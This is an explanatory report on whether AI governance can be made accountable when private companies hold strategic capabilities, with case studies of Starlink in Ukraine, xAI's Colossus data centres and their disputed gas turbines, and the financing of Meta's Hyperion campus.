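# Whether AI governance can be made accountable when private companies hold strategic capabilities

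## How strategic capabilities moved from governments to companies, and what accountability requires

A strategic capability is one that can change a country's security or its standing among states. Military communications and code-breaking have long counted as strategic capabilities, and frontier AI, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, now does too. For most of the twentieth century, governments built such capabilities themselves, or paid for them and tightly controlled who else could have them. Today a few private companies hold some of the most important ones, so unelected people make decisions that used to belong to ministers and generals. This is an old constitutional problem, and it now arises in AI governance, the rules and institutions through which societies try to direct how AI is built and used. Whether these people can be held accountable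 for their decisions depends partly on how accountability is defined.

### From state programmes to private ones

Nuclear technology is the clearest case of state control. The United States developed the atomic bomb in a secret wartime programme, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then made the federal government the owner of the country's fissile material. Companies ran plants under contract but could not own the material they produced. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2026) recounts British and American campaigns to put first military aviation and then atomic energy under international organisations. Both campaigns failed, and nuclear weapons stayed with national governments. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain, under which countries would receive nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful use if they gave up seeking the bomb.

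States controlled satellites and cryptography, the making and breaking of codes, a little less tightly. Governments launched the first satellites, and the US military built the navigation system GPS. Intelligence agencies did most cryptography until the 1970s, and until 1996 the US government listed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In *Non-State Entities and National Security*, Kris (2026) adds radar, microelectronics and the internet to the technologies in which government played a key role. He acknowledges that the contrast with the present can be overstated, because private firms also invented useful things in the past. In April 2026 he thought states were "probably still preeminent in cryptography", though that was before the weaknesses AI companies found later that year. He finds, however, that companies often lead in cloud computing, advanced chips,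 biometrics and autonomous systems, and much of the relevant data and expert staff has also moved to companies.

Kris also points to a change in what governments buy, from equipment sold by arms makers to continuing services sold by technology companies. This change matters at least as much as who invents the technology. A government that has bought a tank keeps it even if the manufacturer later objects to the war, but one that subscribes to a satellite network or an AI model depends on the supplier every day. The older arms makers also lived mainly off government orders, while today's technology companies earn much of their money from civilian and foreign customers and can afford to refuse a government's business.

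Frontier AI differs from the earlier technologies because companies built it from the beginning. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, compares it with the internet, which began in 1969 as a US Defense Department project linking four university computers. Private investors waited until the network showed commercial promise, and by the time firms entered in large numbers in the 1990s, publicly funded researchers had settled the basic protocols. Machine learning showed commercial promise early, and a small number of technology firms already had the data, the engineers and, later, the compute, or processing power, to develop it. Industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2024. The underlying science is less private, since, as *Silicon Sovereigns* notes, the line of models behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. Universities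 stopped competing as training grew expensive, and the growth of private data centres has widened the gap between them and companies.

Kim argues that governments lose sight of where a technology is heading when they take no part in building it. With AI, even the firms discover what a model can do only after training it. She does not conclude that governments must build their own models. When genetically modified crops arrived in the 1990s, governments set the rules without running rival breeding programmes. They decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to prove safety beforehand.

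### What it means to hold someone to account

Accountability has a stricter meaning in its standard academic definition than in everyday use, where the word is applied loosely and often as a compliment. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or even a journalist.

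Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some consider reporting and debate enough, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it an actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be legal. A minister may have to resign under an unwritten rule, and an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failing to a parliament that has that power. The obligation to explain can also be informal or self-imposed, as in a voluntary audit. A company's own promises can therefore create accountability, but not if the company faces no possible consequences for breaking them.

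Publishing documents is not enough for accountability, because no particular body has to read them or respond. Consulting the public before a decision is not enough either, because it lets people contribute but does not oblige the decision-maker to justify the result. Control is broader than accountability, since a government can steer a firm with subsidies or orders without asking it to explain itself.

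Bovens wrote about public bodies, which are given their powers, whereas companies mostly acquired their strategic capabilities through investment. Grant and Keohane's *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005) is more helpful here because it offers two models of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account. Under the delegation model, it is those who entrusted them with power, and under the participation model, it is those affected by that power. The World Bank looks well supervised under the delegation model, because states sit on its board and control its money, but badly supervised under the participation model, because the poor people affected by its loans have little say. A company fares worse than the Bank, because the shareholders who delegate power to its managers have little reason to object when the firm gains at the expense of outsiders.

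Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability in world politics: hierarchical, supervisory, fiscal, legal, market, peer and reputational. A firm faces supervision and the courts in its home country. Abroad, they find, only the market and reputational mechanisms remain, and these work unevenly. Activists could hurt Nike over conditions in its suppliers' factories because Nike sold shoes to the public under a famous name. A company that sells computing power to governments has less to fear from a boycott.

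They also require that both sides recognise the standards and each other's authority, so brute force does not count as accountability. A state that bombs or bankrupts an opponent may restrain it, and politicians may call this "holding it accountable", but the state has not judged the opponent against an agreed standard.

Five questions follow from these definitions and apply to any arrangement. The first is who decides. This can be hard to establish when a decision has passed through a board, a safety team and a government customer, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The second is who must be told, since the obligation to explain begins with a duty to inform somebody in particular. The third is who can check, since a forum that can ask questions but has only the company's word for the answers is in a weak position. The fourth is who can stop or punish. This is deliberately broader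 than the definition, since Grant and Keohane class a veto before the event as a check and balance and reserve "accountability" for judgement afterwards. It would be perverse to leave out the power to stop when a capability could do irreversible harm. The fifth is to whom the decider answers, which includes whether that forum represents those who granted the power, those who live with its effects, or neither.

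### Why treaties stop at the state

An international treaty would not hold AI companies to account directly, even though they sell across borders, because treaties create duties for the states that join them, not for companies. In traditional international law, as Grant and Keohane explain, firms are subject to the laws of whichever states have jurisdiction over them. A treaty therefore binds a company only when a state joins it and then uses its own law to impose duties on companies in its territory. If a state joins but never imposes those duties, a company that ignores the treaty has usually broken no law, and other governments can complain only to that company's government.

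World Trade Organization rulings bind states, which must often change domestic rules for firms in order to comply. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is unusually explicit in making each state responsible for its companies' activities in space and requiring it to authorise and supervise them. The Chemical Weapons Convention even lets international inspectors into private plants, though again through duties that each member state writes into its law.

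United Nations documents on AI use weaker language for companies than for states. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states committed to making their digital legislation comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. A General Assembly resolution earlier that year "encourages" the private sector to obey the law, which companies presumably already had to do.

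Several instruments fall between a company's promise to itself and a treaty with inspections. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a list that runs from ethical codes and industry self-governance through contracts, licensing and standards to international agreements and domestic laws with effect abroad. Five forms matter most for accountability.

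| Form | Who writes the rule | Who can check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company, or an evaluator it lets in | Lost reputation or customers |
| Contract | The company and its customer | The customer, if the contract allows audits | Cancellation, non-payment or a lawsuit |
| Licensing | A government agency with power from a statute | The agency, before the activity begins and often afterwards | Refusal or loss of permission |
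| Statute | A legislature | Regulators and courts | Fines, court orders, sometimes prosecution |
| Treaty with inspection | States together | International inspectors | Pressure on the state, which must act against the company under its own law |

The table ranks measures by formality, which is a poor guide to how strongly they constrain a company. A contract with a customer the company depends on may constrain it more than a statute that nobody enforces. Export control, the power to forbid or license supply to foreigners, is a form of licensing that can be very restrictive. Governments also have options outside the table. Kris suggests that a government could regulate an indispensable security company as a public utility, much as the United States once treated the telephone monopoly AT&T. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes a more drastic precedent, the East India Company, which had its own army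 and, early in the nineteenth century, half of the world's trade. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British Parliament dissolved the company by statute and transferred its territories and troops to the Crown.

### Do states still set the terms?

In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman argues that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, rather than between East and West or North and South. Users have the strongest interest in restraint but hardly any leverage over the companies, which have the leverage but no interest in restraint that would reduce their profits. Governments outside the European Union have mostly hesitated to legislate for fear of losing a competitive advantage, and when they go to court their lawyers are outmatched. His later essay argues more carefully that states can still regulate markets and control strategic inputs, but that their authority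 "no longer maps neatly onto the sources of power that matter ...", because private firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

*States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, by the international lawyer Daugirdas, argues that states, not corporations, are still sovereign, in practice as well as in law. Private actors take part in international institutions only where states let them in, and states change their minds. At the World Health Organization, where the Gates Foundation had become the second-largest contributor, developing countries led a push for rules on dealings with private bodies. The private board that writes international accounting standards had to accept a state-controlled monitoring body once more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. In 2021 the Chinese government's campaign against its own technology platforms cut their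 market value by a trillion dollars. In 2026 the Pentagon was willing to label Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, a supply chain risk.

Natorski finds that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out international commitments on AI, no matter how many companies attend the meetings. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, list ways a state can influence AI companies, including antitrust cases, compulsory safety evaluations, export controls on chips and access to the electricity grid. They stress that states and AI companies strengthen each other as often as they clash. States can also use procurement. Kris reports that US defence and civilian purchasing policies now require suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of what they sell.

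The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Chesterman cites American export controls on advanced chips as proof of state power, and adds a qualification that his critics do not really answer. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights of certain advanced models, the numerical values that a model learns in training. The next administration kept the chip controls but declined to enforce the rule on weights, so the government had the power throughout, but its use depended on who held office.

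Daugirdas's examples show that governments can exclude companies and hurt them badly, but they are less relevant to the decisions Chesterman has in mind. Controlling admission to the World Health Organization's meetings does not give anyone control over the release of an AI model, and Natorski's state-led commitments are soft law, which is not binding. Many of Singh and Reuel's levers are actions a state could take. But much of Chesterman's evidence shows governments that were unwilling to act, and he sometimes writes as though they were unable to. Unwilling governments can quickly change their minds, as Britain's did about the East India Company.

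Neither position settles the question of accountability, because a state can have power over a company without holding it accountable. Grant and Keohane's point about coercion also applies within a country. An official who ruins a firm for displeasing him has used his power without judging the firm by an agreed standard. Kris worries that companies that limit what armies and intelligence services may do "don't answer to the voters", and that governments that bully or buy those companies gain a reach into media, science and private life that voters never gave them. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, fears a merger of corporate and state power more than a victory for either. If that happened, the state could be firmly in charge without anyone being accountable.

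### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX, the rocket company Elon Musk runs, also operates Starlink, a satellite network that provides internet access through small portable terminals. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in early 2022, SpaceX had sent terminals there and switched on coverage, which kept the Ukrainian government and army connected.

Months later Ukraine wanted coverage extended to Crimea so that it could guide drone submarines against Russian naval targets. Musk refused, fearing escalation, and according to Bremmer, even the Pentagon could not persuade him. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off existing coverage. Isaacson then corrected himself, saying that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea and that Musk had declined to turn it on. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage on a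 separate occasion, during Ukraine's counter-offensive around Kherson in the autumn of 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. A service that SpaceX had provided by its own choice was now under a government contract. But the Pentagon withheld the terms on security grounds, so outsiders could not tell whether SpaceX had given up any control over coverage.

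By January 2026 Russian forces were flying attack drones with Starlink terminals on board. Ukraine's government responded by setting up a "whitelist" of approved terminals with SpaceX. Terminals not on the list stop working in Ukraine. Soldiers register through a secure military system, businesses online and civilians at a public service centre, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*. Censor.NET's *Starlink registration* (2026) reported that the defence ministry said authorised terminals would work only when stationary or moving slowly. The scheme is still running, and 24 Kanal's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (2026) described a small simplification of the paperwork on 30 November. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk 'may change his mind' on using Starlink over Russian territory* (2026) called Musk's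 decision to cut off Russian forces crucial to Ukraine's battlefield successes that year.

Starlink terminals do not work inside Russia, and Ukraine wants them to, so that its drones can destroy missile launchers there. *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*, from UNITED24 Media, gives President Zelensky's August account of the negotiations. He said his defence ministry had told him that SpaceX agreed and that only American political approval was missing. He asked President Trump for that approval and discussed the cost of more than $1 billion with European Union leaders. When he and Trump next met, Trump told him that Musk had refused.

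It is still unclear who decides whether Ukraine can use Starlink for strikes on Russia. The Financial Times reported on 30 August that Musk was open to the idea and that the White House would have to approve it. Three sources told the Kyiv Independent that he was still against it (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*, 2026). In September, Trump advised Zelensky to talk to Musk, according to an anonymous official cited in UNN's *Zelenskyy again discussed access to Starlink with Trump for striking targets*. UNN's *It will all end for Putin* (2026) reported no agreement by mid-October. That month Zelensky also complained that limits on the service were hampering defence against drones, according to CBS News' *Ukraine still unable to intercept Russian drones due to Starlink restrictions* (2026). Radio Svoboda's *Зеленский* reported that the connection kept cutting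 out at high speed, despite what Trump had said.

The answers to the five questions are tolerable for the whitelist. The Ukrainian government and SpaceX decide together, users know the procedure, and an unregistered terminal stops working. The answers for coverage are bad. It is unclear which of two parties decides, and each has at some point appeared to be waiting for the other. No public rule required either of them to tell Ukraine, whose president learned of the refusal from a third party. If Isaacson's correction is right, coverage is also hard to check, since in 2022 the Ukrainians planned an operation based on a mistaken belief about where the service worked.

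The power to stop or punish Musk lies with the US government, which licenses SpaceX's satellites, buys its services, and must supervise its activities in orbit under the Outer Space Treaty. But RBC-Ukraine's *Trump rejected Zelenskyy's secret request over Starlink*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Trump did not want to negotiate with Musk over the coverage. Musk answers to SpaceX's owners and American authorities, so he has a forum of sorts on the delegation model, but he has none on the participation model because the Ukrainians whose lives depend on his choices cannot call him to account. He was responsive, in Bovens's sense, when he agreed to cut off the Russian terminals, but if he had refused, Kyiv could have done little except ask again.

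## Electricity and computing power: the Colossus data centres

SpaceX also owns xAI, the AI company behind the chatbot Grok. xAI has built two of the world's largest data centres, Colossus and Colossus 2, around Memphis, Tennessee. Data centres like these house specialised chips for training and running AI models, and the largest can draw more electricity than the city of San Diego. xAI generated much of its electricity itself, and its opponents say it did so without the permits it needed. Meta, the owner of Facebook, took a more conventional route for a similar project in Louisiana, where a regulated utility is building power plants to supply the site. The two companies dealt with different public bodies, and different people will pay if something goes wrong.

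### Building at speed

The first Colossus occupies a former appliance factory in Memphis, which xAI filled with 100,000 processors in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. It opened in late summer 2024 and had doubled its computing power by February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, finds that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since the first Colossus opened.

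Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reconstructs the growth of the second site from satellite images and company filings. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025. By October, a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia chips was running on about 239 megawatts (MW). The site had doubled in size by April 2026 and nearly doubled again by mid-June, to 946 MW and at least 440,000 chips. Epoch converts chips of different generations into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that could do the same work. By that measure, the site has 1.1 million, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion, and Epoch expects 1.8 million early in 2027. xAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor all use the site.

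Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* places Colossus 2 second in the world, behind a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain because Epoch often has to infer power from the cooling equipment visible on a site, and it expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

### Generating power without the grid

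In the United States, a company that wants several hundred megawatts normally applies to the local utility. The utility studies whether its lines and power stations can carry the load and builds whatever is missing. If other customers' bills will cover some of the cost, the utility usually needs a state commission's approval. This can take years, and other applicants may be ahead in the queue. An energy specialist quoted in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* considers it "extremely common" for energy to determine how fast American AI developers grow. A Shanghai consultant in the same article calls grid connection "a non-issue" for new data centres in China.

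A company that burns gas beside its own data centre can skip most of this, because the electricity doesn't travel over the public grid. xAI takes some power from the local utility and brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines, averaging about 18 MW each, for the rest. It put them in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from Colossus 2. Epoch suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi for faster approval.

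xAI thereby avoided a utility's study of the load and a commission's questions about whether the plant was necessary and who would pay for it. It still needed land and a gas supply. It also had to deal with the Clean Air Act, the federal law that requires large sources of pollution to have permits before anyone builds or runs them. Equipment is a further limit, since waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years. A company that leaves the utility's queue may end up in the turbine makers' queue instead, and SpaceX has begun making turbine blades itself.

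### The permit dispute

The first Colossus had already caused a dispute over turbines. xAI ran as many as 35 there, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI that it understood the Southaven turbines would be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on its trailer, and that such turbines could run for up to a year without air permits. At least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW were on site by April 2026, according to the NAACP's complaint as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

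xAI also sought a permit for a permanent plant with 41 turbines. The department granted it on 10 March 2026, three weeks after a contentious public hearing. Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* calls that timeline "absurdly short". The centre, which represents the NAACP, has appealed, arguing that the permit rests on data that understate the pollution. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, noted that an xAI official had discussed the project at the White House a week before the decision. The timing is suggestive, but Mississippi's regulators had been accommodating since the previous summer and may not have needed any encouragement.

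On 14 April the NAACP sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens take polluters to court. It wants the court to shut down the unpermitted turbines, order better pollution controls and impose penalties. WIRED's *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* used emails between the state regulator and a consultant to report that xAI was still expanding. By October the number of turbines in dispute had reached 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). In its complaint, the NAACP estimated that the plant could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. It later raised that estimate to more than 5,000 tons.

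The federal government took the company's side. In June, the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* asked the court to let the government join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it "with prejudice", which would stop the NAACP from bringing it again. The department argued that the executive branch should control the enforcement of federal law and called the data centre a matter of "paramount national security". E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights* reports that the department relies on Grok.

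Judge Debra Brown let the government join but on 19 October refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. On 30 October she rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and that citizen suits do not take over the President's powers, because the plaintiffs seek redress for harm to themselves. The law firm Greenberg Traurig had predicted that a ruling for the NAACP would confirm that a regulator's inaction, or even its approval, does not necessarily prevent a private lawsuit. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, or whether the turbines must stop while the case continues.

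The law has therefore worked well, but slowly. Colossus 2 had about 490 MW of computing hardware when the NAACP sued and nearly twice as much when Brown ruled. In August the company said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, though that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026). Mississippi has given some of the temporary turbines another five months because the permanent ones are late.

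Fines are unlikely to deter a company this large. The NAACP is asking for up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). A full year at that rate comes to about $45 million, roughly a thousandth of the estimated cost of the site. Even if the court counted each of the original 27 turbines separately, the yearly total would be about $1.2 billion. An order to switch the turbines off would deter the company much more, because it would leave very expensive chips idle.

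The turbines at Colossus have been easier to monitor than to stop. Journalists obtained official emails through a public records request, and Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* shows thermal drone footage of turbines running nearly two weeks after, according to Earthjustice, the federal Environmental Protection Agency ruled that such machines need permits. Neither required xAI's cooperation. A site this large is hard to hide, which is one reason some proposals for international inspection of AI begin with counting chips.

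### Meta and the regulated utility

Meta's Hyperion data centre, which outside investors largely financed, is in Richland Parish in northeast Louisiana. Its electricity will come from the utility Entergy. Because Entergy has a monopoly over its territory, the elected Louisiana Public Service Commission decides whether it may build new power plants and which costs it may pass on to customers.

On 20 August 2025 the commission approved three 754 MW gas plants for the project over the objections of environmental, consumer and industrial groups, as S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reported. The vote was 4–1, and The Lens put the cost of the plants at $3.2 billion. Two of them should start running in late 2028, according to the American Public Power Association. That is more than three years after approval, whereas xAI's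 first cluster at Colossus 2 was running within eight months of the start of land clearing.

Meta's contract with Entergy lasts 15 years, about half the average life of a gas turbine. Meta is paying $1.2 billion for substations and transmission upgrades, but The Hayride's *Louisiana regulators approve infrastructure upgrades to handle Meta data center* reports that other customers must pay at least $470 million for a new transmission line whether or not Meta stays.

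If Meta leaves when the contract ends, someone will have to pay what is still owed on the plants. Larry Hand, an Entergy vice-president, considers this a small risk because by 2041 Entergy will have old plants to retire and could replace them with generators that Meta has helped to pay for. That is plausible if Louisiana still needs the electricity. If it does not, the commission will have to choose between raising other customers' bills and making Entergy's shareholders absorb the loss. A critic of the deal told News From The States that the commission has not historically made Entergy absorb such losses. Entergy also maintains that it can change its contract with Meta without the commission's permission, as long as it reports the change.

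The safeguards have since weakened. In March 2026 Entergy proposed seven more plants of the same size for a second Meta data centre next to the first. The investment could exceed $21 billion. A Meta subsidiary would cover the costs for 20 years, and Entergy promises other customers about $2.7 billion in savings. Straight Arrow News' *In race for AI data centers, regulators move to fast-track Louisiana gas* reports that Entergy did not explain the savings figure when asked. In April the commission voted 4–1 to fast-track the application. WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026) reports that this removed two of the usual checks, competitive bidding and an independent recommendation from an administrative judge. The dissenting commissioner, Davante Lewis, has asked what customers will owe if Meta does not renew after 20 years, according to WBRZ's *PSC votes 4-1 to fast-track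 Entergy's proposal for billions in energy investments*.

There are also doubts about the commission's independence. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, in support of the Meta project and one for the carmaker Hyundai. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that one of the plants already under construction for Meta is over its original budget. The commission is due to vote on the seven new plants on 16 December. On 2 December, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that local groups had asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track procedure without telling the public.

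Even so, the Louisiana arrangement comes closer to accountability than the one in Southaven. In Louisiana, a public body must examine the costs and can refuse approval, and voters can remove its members. xAI's turbines in Southaven probably added nothing to the bills of captive utility customers like Entergy's, but the people who breathe the exhaust had no comparable body to protect them and had to go to court.

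### Who owns the computers

In 2019 governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and companies owned under 40 per cent. By 2025 governments and universities owned about 15 per cent and companies about 80 per cent. The known machines account for only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the exact shares are unreliable. But the shift is very large, and the true private share may be higher because companies disclose less about their machines than governments do.

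Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent early in 2024. Many frontier developers rent from them. Epoch AI notes that xAI, before SpaceX bought it, was the only major company specialising in AI development that owned most of the compute it used, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Anthropic now uses Colossus 2, which belongs to a competitor. The company that decides what a model may do therefore often relies on machines that another company could switch off.

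The largest government supercomputers are much smaller than the leading private sites. China's LineShine, in Shenzhen, uses 42 MW. It is the fastest machine on the November 2026 Top500, which ranks supercomputers by a scientific benchmark. The largest American one, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses 30 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Colossus 2 has more than 20 times the electrical power of LineShine and more than 30 times that of El Capitan.

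Power alone is a crude comparison because these machines do different work. The Top500 benchmark tests the high-precision arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, while AI models need much less precision. LineShine has no specialised AI chips. In March 2025 El Capitan had 22 per cent of the AI performance of the first Colossus, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is 4 per cent of what Colossus 2 has now.

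| Machine or site | Owner | Power | AI compute in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| El Capitan, California | US government | 30 MW | about 44,000 |
| LineShine, Shenzhen | Chinese national centre | 42 MW | no comparable figure |

The US government is trying to catch up by working with companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips. At the conversion rate Epoch uses for Colossus 2, that would be about 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Colossus 2's present size. AMD gets about half the computing time on Lux, a new machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for which it supplied the chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer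 Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Governments that own few machines can still rent computing power from cloud companies, but this leaves them dependent on their suppliers, as the Ukrainian army is on Starlink.

The Horinger data centre, which the Chinese technology company Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia, shows that computing power depends on chips as well as electricity. In November, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the site's AI computing capacity at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives it 170 MW, 18 per cent of the American site's power. It gets much less computing from each megawatt because Huawei's chips are less efficient. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes from Epoch's findings that China is short of chips rather than electricity.

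### Power over governments?

Singh and Reuel list access to the electricity grid among states' means of influence over AI companies. xAI avoided this constraint only because Mississippi was willing to treat a large power station as a collection of vehicles. The company still needed official permission to run independently of the grid, and it is now in court over whether that permission was lawful.

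xAI gains little leverage from generating electricity, because nobody else relies on its turbines, but it gains more from promising investment. It has announced $20 billion for its Southaven operation, and a state that insists on stricter terms may lose such a project to a neighbour. Louisiana's governor ordered agencies to speed up permits for much the same reason. Compute also matters to the federal government, which uses the AI models that run on it. In the NAACP case, the Justice Department argued that the country's security depended on xAI's data centre.

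But the Justice Department, Mississippi's regulators and most of Louisiana's commissioners wanted the data centres built, and the companies did not force any government to act. This looks more like the merger of corporate and state power that Bremmer fears than a victory of companies over states. It is still bad for accountability, because the officials who should have been checking the companies had reasons to be lenient.

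Governments have the most control over chips. American export controls restrict what Huawei can make and buy, and Epoch estimates that it will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Smugglers evade the controls, and by the end of 2025 they had probably brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China, roughly a third of the country's total. Export controls are the strongest power the US government has used over compute, but they protect its lead over China and don't restrain American companies at home. SpaceX, for example, needs no export licence to install Nvidia chips in Memphis.

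Local opposition is less predictable. At least 36 American data centres were blocked or stalled between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *China’s secret weapon in AI race with US*. *Суд разрешил продолжить иск против xAI из-за 35 газовых турбин дата-центра Colossus* (2026) reports that New York recently adopted a moratorium on large new data centres and that other states and cities are considering restrictions. Opponents have the most influence before construction begins, and a company with money and several possible sites can try somewhere else. In Southaven, the hearing on the permanent plant took place in February 2026, about four months after the temporary turbines began powering Colossus 2.

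## Finance: how Meta's Hyperion data centre was funded

Louisiana's regulators had to approve the gas plants that will power Meta's Hyperion data centre, but no public body had to approve the roughly $27 billion in funding for the campus itself. Meta let outside investors own most of the campus and agreed to rent it from them, although it could have borrowed the money in its own name. This arrangement kept nearly all of the debt off Meta's accounts.

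### The owners and the lenders

In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a firm that specialises in private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. The funds own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent. Meta (2025) announced that each side would pay its share of the development costs, which comes to about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. These costs cover buildings, power, cooling and network connections, but not chips. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds paid in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid about $3 billion to Meta.

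Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its share through Beignet Investor, a special-purpose company. Such a company exists for a single transaction, so its lenders have a claim on that project but not on its owners' other assets. Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm that advised the largest lenders, describes Blue Owl's funds raising $27.3 billion and investing it in the joint venture, though some press accounts treat Beignet as the venture itself. Beignet had about $27 billion of debt and $2.5 billion of equity, according to PE Insights' *Pimco books $2bn gain on $27bn Meta data centre debt*, so lenders supplied almost eleven dollars for every dollar from the owners.

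The debt is larger than Blue Owl's share of the construction costs, probably because Beignet must pay interest for more than three years before it receives any rent. *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23, gives the interest rate as 6.58 per cent, or about $1.8 billion a year, which would account for most of the difference.

The asset manager PIMCO initially held about $18 billion of the bonds, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Beignet sold the bonds under Rule 144A, which lets companies sell securities to large institutions without registering them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Members of the public could therefore own the bonds only through funds that manage their savings.

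### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, though Meta can renew for up to 20 years in total. Meta (2026) put the rent for the initial terms at $12.31 billion in its first-quarter report to the SEC. That is far too little to repay the bonds. Interest would take about $7 billion over the four years, and even if all the remaining rent went to bondholders, Beignet would still owe roughly $22 billion.

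Few investors would lend for more than 20 years on the strength of a four-year lease, so Meta added a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions hold, it must pay the difference between the campus's market value and a threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If the campus is worth more than the threshold, Meta pays nothing. Using the starting threshold, the sums look like this:

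| Value of the campus when Meta leaves | Meta's payment | Value plus payment |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | nothing | $35 billion |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | $28 billion |
| $5 billion | $23 billion | $28 billion |

Meta therefore bears most of the loss if it leaves and the campus has become hard to let. Blue Owl's funds could lose their equity and the profit they hoped for. The bondholders lose mainly if Meta cannot pay, or if it successfully argues that the conditions for payment have not been met. They are also fairly safe after the guarantee ends, since Meta's last chance to leave comes after 16 years. If Meta renews the lease then, it owes rent until about 2049, when the bonds fall due.

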